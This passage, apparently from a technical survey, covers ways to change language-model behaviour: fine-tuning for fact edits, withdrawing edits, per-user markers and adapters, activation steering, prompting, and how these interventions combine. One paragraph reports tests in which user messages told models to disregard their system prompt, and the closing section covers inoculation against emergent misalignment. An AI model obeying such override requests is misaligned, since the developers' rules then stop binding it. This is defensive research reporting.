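| Fine-tuning with better records and loss | 62.0 | 86.5 |

The improved version calculated the loss only on the answer. For each edit, it also added 15 variants of the prompt and 20 facts that should not change. Because of these extra facts, the CounterFact score for leaving other facts alone rose from 38.0 to 72.0. This agrees with Wong's warning against training on corrections alone.

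However, the edited model wrote much worse text. A fluency measure based on the variety of its word sequences fell from 622 to 352. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training raised fluency to 609 but reduced the CounterFact score to 84.8. All 10,000 edits were made in a single fit, so the result does not show that a model can learn them one after another.

#### The order of training

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) blame the earlier failures on how researchers had applied fine-tuning. Many had trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes over all the records. Yang and colleagues compared the two schedules using the same methods, the same 1,000 ZsRE facts and one record per step. The table gives their results, in percent, for a Llama model with 8 billion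 parameters. FT-M directly trains a small part of the model, while AdaLoRA and RoseLoRA train adapters.

| Method | Facts learned, one at a time | Facts learned, several passes | General ability, one at a time | General ability, several passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 | 1.0 | 57.1 | 57.4 |

Yang and colleagues tracked five groups of facts through training and found that the model forgot the early groups as it learned later ones. When training made several passes over the facts, recall of all five groups improved together. RoseLoRA still learned almost nothing, which they attribute to its strict limits on which weights can change.

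Under either schedule, FT-M scored well below the unedited model's 57.3 on general ability, and with a Mistral model the new schedule slightly lowered FT-M's score. Yang and colleagues then used larger batches and trained only one carefully chosen part of each model. The Llama model learned 99.0% of 3,000 ZsRE facts, applied 75.8% of them to reworded prompts, and kept a general ability score of 57.0. Training took 0.27 seconds per fact. AlphaEdit, the direct editing method from the belief experiments, took 12.3 seconds per fact and taught only 64.5% of them. With 100,000 facts, fine-tuning still taught nearly all of them but was less successful with reworded prompts.

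#### Whether edits arrive one at a time

Yang and colleagues argue that edits rarely arrive strictly one by one in practice, but *HiEdit* (2026) calls 8,000 single edits a more practical test than the same facts in groups. Simple fine-tuning does badly with many single edits in a row. In *EtCon* (2025), the share of facts learned with FT-M fell from 16.6% to almost zero as the number of edits grew to 3,000. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested fine-tuning with a new LoRA for each edit, merged into the model before the next one, and reports that performance degraded rapidly over thousands of edits.

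These findings are compatible. Fine-tuning works well when the model can be trained again on earlier facts, and badly otherwise. A developer who keeps all the records can always retrain on them, even if the edits arrive one at a time. The remaining problem is the computation needed to do so after every edit.

At 0.27 seconds per fact, one fit on 3,000 facts takes 13.5 minutes. Refitting on all the facts so far after each new one would take about 338 hours in total, because each fit includes more facts than the last. Refitting after every 100 facts takes 3.5 hours in total, so batching edits saves most of the time while still training on the old records. These figures are for short facts, and a behaviour such as admitting ignorance may be easier or harder to preserve.

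### Withdrawing an edit

Suppose a developer adds 500 invented records and the assistant then starts to express doubt about the Moon landing. If nothing else has changed, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous model, which requires no training and returns the weights exactly to what they were. If the developer has made other edits since, restoring that model would remove those too, so the developer has to delete the 500 records, keep the later edits, and refit from the base model.

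The refitted model has never trained on the withdrawn records, so it can't have learned anything from them directly. The records may still influence it indirectly if the developer used the faulty model to write or choose later records. Refitting requires the developer to have kept the base model, every version of the dataset and the training recipe.

The alternative is to leave the edit in place and counteract it by training on corrections, such as confident answers about the Moon landing. In the example of Alexander's tomb, two of the original ten responses say "nobody knows", so the optimum is 20%. Adding ten more of these responses raises it to 12 out of 20, or 60%. Deleting the ten added records brings it back to 20%. To get the same result by correction, the developer would have to add 40 mosque responses, since 12 out of 60 is 20%.

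Corrections also cover only the problems the developer has noticed. The same invented records may have made the assistant hesitant about medicine or history, and corrective answers about the Moon may not fix that. In the inoculation experiments, a trait could disappear from ordinary answers yet return easily under a different prompt. Corrections are useful as a temporary repair, or when nobody has the original records, but they don't produce the model that would have existed without the edit.

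A third option is to estimate how deleting the records would change the weights and apply that change directly. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, restrict this calculation to the 10% of the weights most relevant to the deleted data. In tests that removed whole classes of image or text data, their method preserved up to 2.12 points more accuracy than earlier influence-based updates. Their mathematical guarantee applies only if the retrained model is close to the current one, so it is harder to rely on when a withdrawal removes hundreds of records that had a large effect.

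### When refitting is cheap

Each fit of the assistant costs $5 in compute, which is less than the $18 audit and far less than 17 hours spent writing records. A cheaper training method would hardly change the total. Even if the real run took ten times as long as estimated, the records would probably still be the largest expense. The developer can therefore afford an exact refit after each group of changes, several seeds, and control runs on the unedited data.

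Compute matters more for large models and repeated comparisons. Repeating Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 11 runs on each of two datasets with the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would take about 6,400 GPU-hours and cost about $19,000. At that scale, it makes sense to try edits on a smaller model first, or to use predictions to reduce the number of candidates.

Searching through many datasets can take a lot of computation even when each fit takes little. Ye and colleagues' candidate datasets had about 150 records each. If a record has 300 tokens, one pass through a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about a second of computation by the rule. Yet they describe scoring a candidate as expensive and noisy, because each one also needs a full evaluation, in which the fitted model answers test prompts and another model judges the answers.

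## Different interventions for different requests

A refit produces one set of weights, which is used for every user's request. The model's only input is the text of the request, including any system prompt and earlier turns of the conversation. **If requests from two users have the same text, the refitted model assigns the same probabilities to the possible responses.** The users may still see different answers, because the software usually samples at random from those probabilities.

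Suppose the assistant serves school pupils, who should learn that nobody knows where Alexander's tomb is, and novelists, who want a best guess. The developer writes 400 records with the same prompt, of which 300 have the same "nobody knows" answer and 100 have the same guess. The model that best fits these records outputs "nobody knows" 75% of the time and the guess 25% of the time, whether a pupil or a novelist is asking.

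Changing the proportions doesn't solve the problem. Let q be the probability of "nobody knows", and let s be the share of requests that come from pupils. The share of requests that get the intended answer is

s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

If pupils and novelists send equal numbers of requests, the model gives the intended answer 50% of the time for any value of q. If pupils send 75% of the requests, a model that always says "nobody knows" gives the intended answer 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the 75 to 25 mixture. To do better, the developer needs some signal that separates the two groups, either in the text or in the software that handles the request.

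### Markers in the records

The developer can put the signal in the text by adding a marker to each record, for example in the system prompt. The model then learns p(y | x, m), the probability of response y given request x and marker m.

| Marker | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a school pupil. | Where is the tomb of Alexander the Great? | Nobody knows. Ancient writers place it in Alexandria, but archaeologists have not found it. |
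| The user is a novelist. | Where is the tomb of Alexander the Great? | The old royal quarter of Alexandria is the likeliest place. |
| None | Where is the tomb of Alexander the Great? | Nobody knows. Ancient writers place it in Alexandria, but archaeologists have not found it. |

With 300 pupil records and 100 novelist records, each marked prompt has only one recorded response, so the optimum is 100% for each group and the unequal numbers no longer affect it. When a user sends a real request, the developer's software adds the right marker, perhaps based on the user's account settings.

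The last row of the table is a contrast record, which shows the model what to do when there is no marker. A toy model shows why it is needed. Suppose the score for guessing, minus the score for "nobody knows", is a + b × m, where m is 1 if the novelist marker is present and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero, so the model guesses half the time. If every record has the marker and a guess, the loss has the same slope for a as for b, so training raises them equally. When each reaches 2, the model guesses 98% of the time with the marker, but also 88% of the time without it.

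Contrast records lower a. With a = −4 and b = 8, the model guesses 98% of the time with the marker and 2% of the time without it.

A real network has many more ways to separate the conditions, but behaviour trained under one condition can still leak into another. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, German leaked from "Alice" to "Bob". Varied prompts reduced leakage in stratified inoculation, which suggests that the assistant's contrast records should also include other kinds of user, such as tourists and teachers.

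Combining markers causes a different problem, because few datasets will cover every combination. Ten markers that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. If one marker indicates that the user is a novelist and another indicates that the user is taking an exam, during which the assistant must not guess, the records have to show how the assistant should respond when both are present. Otherwise its behaviour depends on which marker happened to acquire the stronger effect.

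A marker that appears in no record has no trained meaning. If the developer later wants a separate response for journalists, a marker naming them will affect the refitted model only through the model's general associations with the word. To train a specific response, the developer has to add new records and refit the model again. Because all the conditions share the same weights, the developer then has to retest the answers given to pupils and novelists.

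### Training a model to follow new instructions

One fine-tuning run can cover many future conditions if it teaches the model to follow a general kind of instruction. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes Focus Instruction Tuning, which trains a model to base its answer on a feature named in the prompt or to ignore that feature, as instructed.

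One of their tasks uses pairs of sentences from a public dataset. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences come from government documents, fiction and travel writing, and the researchers assigned one of the three labels to each genre. Suppose they assigned "neither" to travel writing. The table shows the correct labels for two contradictory sentences from a travel guide.

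| Focus instruction | Correct label |
|---|---|
| None | Contradiction |
| Focus on the relation between the sentences | Contradiction |
| Ignore the genre | Contradiction |
| Focus on the genre | Neither |
| Focus on the genre and ignore the relation | Neither |

Each time a pair of sentences comes up in training, the program picks a focus instruction at random and works out the matching label. In 5% of cases it gives no focus instruction, and it divides the other 95% equally among the focus instructions. The cases without a focus instruction serve as contrast records, because they teach the ordinary task and preserve the default behaviour.

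The researchers chose the sentences so that the genre's label matched the true relation in a third of the pairs, as it would by chance. The instruction to focus on the genre therefore changes the correct label in two thirds of the pairs. If the two labels had matched 90% of the time, a model could have ignored the instruction and still been right on most records.

Lamb and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and ran each experiment four times. As a baseline, they trained the same models on the same sentences and labels but left out the focus instructions. This recreates the problem of the pupils and novelists, since the same text appears with conflicting labels. The models trained with the instructions followed them much more accurately than both the baseline and models that saw four worked examples in the prompt.

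#### What carries over without another fit

The researchers ran two tests to measure how far the skill extends. One used three genres that were absent from training. When told to focus on the relation or ignore the genre, the models chose the correct label more than 80% of the time. When told to focus on the genre, they did badly, because no training record showed which label went with each new genre. Their predictions still changed with the instruction.

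The other test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which a social stereotype suggests one of the answers. The researchers trained the models to focus on or ignore six kinds of bias and then tested them on three more. The models were about as accurate on the new kinds as on the trained ones.

The difference probably arose because pretraining had already taught the models common stereotypes, but not the arbitrary link between a genre and a label. This suggests that a well-designed fit might let the assistant follow a new instruction such as "be especially careful with medical history", but would not let it interpret an arbitrary code such as "mode 7".

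Paraphrasing each type of instruction in ten ways made almost no difference to accuracy on the sentence task. The method also worked with Qwen models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, though accuracy generally rose with size.

The evidence on side effects varies in quality. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the Llama model scored 30.4% before training and 29.6% afterwards, and the Mistral model scored 29.4% and 29.0%. All four scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the test could hardly have detected a loss of knowledge. In a better check, GPT-4o rated answers to 500 general requests from 1 to 5. The three models' average ratings changed by −0.06, 0 and +0.04, none of them statistically significant changes.

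Most of these experiments asked the models to choose between fixed labels. A smaller one with free-form answers also succeeded, but the researchers struggled with overlapping features. They tested instructions to focus on one feature while ignoring another, and left instructions that name several features to focus on or ignore for future work, so the problem of uncovered combinations remains.

### An adapter for each intervention

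Adapters let part of the weights differ between requests. The developer trains one LoRA on the pupils' records and another on the novelists' records, and the server chooses between them when a request arrives. If x is the input to a layer, W its base weights, and A_k and B_k the two thin matrices of adapter k, the layer's output is

xW + xA_kB_k

The developer could add A_kB_k to W in advance, which is called merging. A merged adapter adds no computation per request, but that copy of the model can apply only one intervention. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so ten merged copies take 160 GB. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls merging impractical when a server must offer many adapters, and notes that swapping adapters during use adds computation.

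Servers process many requests together because the GPU then has to read each base weight from memory only once for the whole batch. Punica and S-LoRA, two systems from 2023, made this possible for requests that use different adapters:

1. Compute xW for every request in the batch together.
2. Group the requests by adapter and compute xA_kB_k for each group.
3. Add the two results and pass them to the next layer.

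S-LoRA also keeps the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only those needed by current requests to the GPU.

The overhead depends on the size of the adapters and on how many different ones a batch uses. Lamb and colleagues put rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices in each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, such an adapter has about 6.8 million weights and takes up 14 MB at 16-bit precision. If 32 requests each use a different one, the GPU reads an extra 218 million weights at each step, or about 2.7% of the base model's 8 billion. With rank-16 adapters on all the main matrices, it reads about 17% more. The actual slowdown also depends on the hardware and software, so the developer has to measure it.

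Separate adapters stop the records written for one group from affecting the answers given to another. The pupils' adapter is never trained on the novelists' records, so a mistake in those records can't change what pupils are told. Adding an adapter for journalists leaves the existing ones unchanged. Users also can't switch adapters by typing a particular phrase, as they might with a marker, unless the server chooses adapters based on the text.

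Because of this separation, a developer who wants to correct a fact for everyone has to change every dataset that contains it and refit every adapter. Each adapter also needs its own evaluation, and checking 50 adapters for side effects would cost $900 at the price of Pope and colleagues' audit. No adapter covers a user who is both a novelist and an exam candidate unless the developer trains one for that combination.

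### Leaving the weights alone

A prompt or a steering vector can also differ from one request to the next, and neither requires a refit. A simple way to build a steering vector is to average a model's activations over texts that contain a concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. Adding the result v to an activation h during use gives

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The developer can choose a different v and α for each request.

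#### How well the methods introduce a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to compare these methods with fine-tuning. The model had to answer an ordinary request while bringing in the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained a separate model or adapter for each concept on 72 responses that contained it.

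Another language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, while a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the request scores 2, 0 and 2 and gets 0 overall. The table shows averages for two Gemma models.

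| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features without a predefined list of concepts. The experimenters steered with the feature whose description matched the target concept.

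Prompting did no better than the best trained methods on the smaller model but much better on the larger one. Full fine-tuning is harder to rank, because the researchers tested it on only 20 concepts and one model. Its training sets were also far smaller than those in most of the data interventions discussed so far, which used thousands of records. Its scores therefore don't show how well full fine-tuning could do with a good dataset.

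The task also suits prompting, because "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction to write, and a higher score means more of the concept without damage to the answer. Fine-tuning did much better than a prompt on the surrogate goal, where the target was an exact rate. A prompt is probably the better choice when the developer can describe the behaviour in words, and records are more useful when the target is a rate or a pattern that is easier to show than to explain.

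#### Better steering vectors

In their later study, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained steering vectors on pairs of responses to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the response with the concept when the vector is added to the activations, and the other response when the vector's direction is removed from them. On a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, a vector trained this way scored 1.27, while a LoRA adapter trained with the same method scored 0.98. The vector's score narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, which scored 1.55.

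Steering did better than prompting when users tried to override the developer's instructions. The researchers took 20 rules about how to respond and tried to suppress the behaviour each one described, while the user's message told the model to disregard its system prompt. On the same 27-billion-parameter model, a steering vector scored 0.73 for suppression, compared with 0.28 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. The prompt placed before the message had scored 0.77 on the 2-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that larger models are easier to override because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

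#### Side effects of steering

Stronger steering makes a model worse at its task. In the AxBench experiments, raising the steering strength α lowered the score for addressing the request with every steering method. In earlier layers, the concept also became less clear once α was too high.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, offer evidence about why. They used steering vectors to make a Qwen model put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They compared each vector's length with the size of the change in activations caused by a prompt containing correct examples of the task. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, while vectors of natural size did almost nothing.

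Steering can therefore work by pushing a model far outside its usual range rather than by recreating its normal state. It was more precise in Llama, which responded selectively to the vector for its task, than in Qwen, which also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. Shih and colleagues chose both cases because steering had a strong effect in them, so the results show how steering can work when it succeeds, but not how often it does.

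Steering may be less precise after fine-tuning. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed the stereotypes in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. A developer who wants to fine-tune an assistant and then steer it for some users should test the two together, because a vector that worked on the base model may not have the same effect after fine-tuning.

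#### Choosing the right intervention

The developer needs a way to choose the prompt, vector or adapter for each request. A simple rule is enough if the choice depends on the user's account. If it depends on the content of the request, the developer has to add a routing step, such as a classifier or, as in the surrogate-goal scaffold, an extra call to a language model.

Even an accurate router can make many mistakes when the condition is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests ask about something nobody knows, and the router detects 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then sends the intervention 9.5 requests that need it and 49.5 that don't, so about 84% of the requests that receive the intervention shouldn't. The intervention therefore also has to work well on ordinary questions.

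### Comparing the methods

Prompting avoids the cost of training but makes every request longer. A 200-token prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model adds 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 200 = 3.2 × 10¹² operations to each request. At the speed and price assumed for the refits, this comes to about $7 per million requests, so the prompt's computation costs more than the assistant's $5 refit after about 750,000 requests. Servers can reduce this cost by storing the computation for a prompt that many requests share.

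Applying a steering vector takes only a few thousand additions per token at each layer where the developer uses it, which is negligible next to the billions of operations the model performs for each token. Generating training data for a new vector can be cheap. In the AxBench study, Wu and colleagues put the cost of each example at less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

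| Method | Precision | Side effects | Cost per request | Cost of a new intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked records | High for trained instructions, uncertain for combinations | Can spread to every condition, because all share the weights | A few extra tokens | New records, a refit and tests of every condition |
| One adapter per intervention | Depends on the records | Limited to requests that use the adapter | Roughly 3% to 17% more weights to read in the example | New records, one adapter fit and its tests |
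| Prompt | Best on AxBench, poor for the surrogate goal | Can shift other behaviour, and users may override it | About $7 per million requests for 200 tokens | Writing and testing a prompt |
| Activation steering | Usually below prompting, but better when users try to override it | Worse answers at high strength | Close to zero | A small set of examples, a vector and a search for the right strength |
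| Routing step | No better than the router's accuracy | Sends some ordinary requests to the wrong intervention | A classifier or an extra model call | A new rule, plus the intervention it selects |

Both steering studies used Gemma models with at most 27 billion parameters, and prompting worked better on the larger ones. Current frontier models are probably even easier to control with a prompt, but the results on overriding instructions suggest that this may help users get round the developer's rules as much as it helps the developer.

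A prompt is a sensible first way to make the assistant behave differently for pupils and novelists, since both behaviours can be described in a sentence. The developer can reserve the refit for behaviour that should be the same for everyone, such as not inventing facts, and train separate adapters only if the prompt proves unreliable.

### Combining interventions

This arrangement applies a prompt to a model that a refit has already changed, so the prompt and the refit have to work together. Developers often change the model again after fine-tuning by compressing it, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

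In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of interventions that edit facts, remove dangerous knowledge or compress the model. They edited facts with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or the direct editing method MEMIT. They applied each pair of interventions in both orders and measured how well each one still worked.

They summarised the results with two numbers. Order-free error is 1 minus the score in the better order, and order sensitivity is the difference between the scores in the two orders. (The paper's formula has the minimum, but its description calls for the maximum, and only the maximum fits the published values.) Both scores can be recovered from these numbers. The table gives the share of edited facts that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got right after both interventions.

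| Edit | Other intervention | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AWQ, 4-bit compression | 99% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ, 4-bit compression | 79% | 43% |
| LoRA | GPTQ, 4-bit compression | 58% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning | RMU, which removes knowledge by disturbing activations | 100% | 99% |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent, which trains against the unwanted text | 100% | 0% |

The same edit could keep almost all of its effect under one compression method and lose much of it under another. Compressing before editing worked better with AWQ, while editing first worked better with GPTQ. General tests did not reveal these differences. With MEMIT and a pruning method called Wanda, changing the order altered the success of the edits by 24 points but hardly affected the MMLU score. The developer should therefore measure the target behaviour on the compressed model that users will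 get, even if its general scores look normal.

Interventions that push in the same direction can reinforce each other. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) adapted a chess model separately to forks, pins and skewers, then applied all three changes together. With LoRA, the average gain in the log-probability of the correct move was 0.38 for each change alone and 0.80 for the combination. Full fine-tuning and steering gave similar results. However, the model only chooses chess moves, and the three tactics are compatible, whereas the pupils' and novelists' adapters teach opposite responses to the same question. In the toy model, their scores for guessing, 4 and −4, add up to 0, so the model goes back to guessing half the time.

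A more relevant test combined inoculation prompting with alignment pretraining, which selects pretraining text to give the base model better tendencies. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied inoculation to two alignment-pretrained models and one ordinary model, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in all three, from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

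The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than 3 percentage points between inoculation's effect on the alignment-pretrained models and its effect on the ordinary one, at all three instruction strengths they tried. That margin is large when the starting rate is about 7%, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of interference with the weaker instructions. With the strongest instruction, almost no misalignment remained in any of the models.

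The result shows that alignment pretraining did not interfere with inoculation, but it does not show that the two protections are additive. Without inoculation, the alignment-pretrained models were about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary one, so alignment pretraining alone provided little protection against this side effect.
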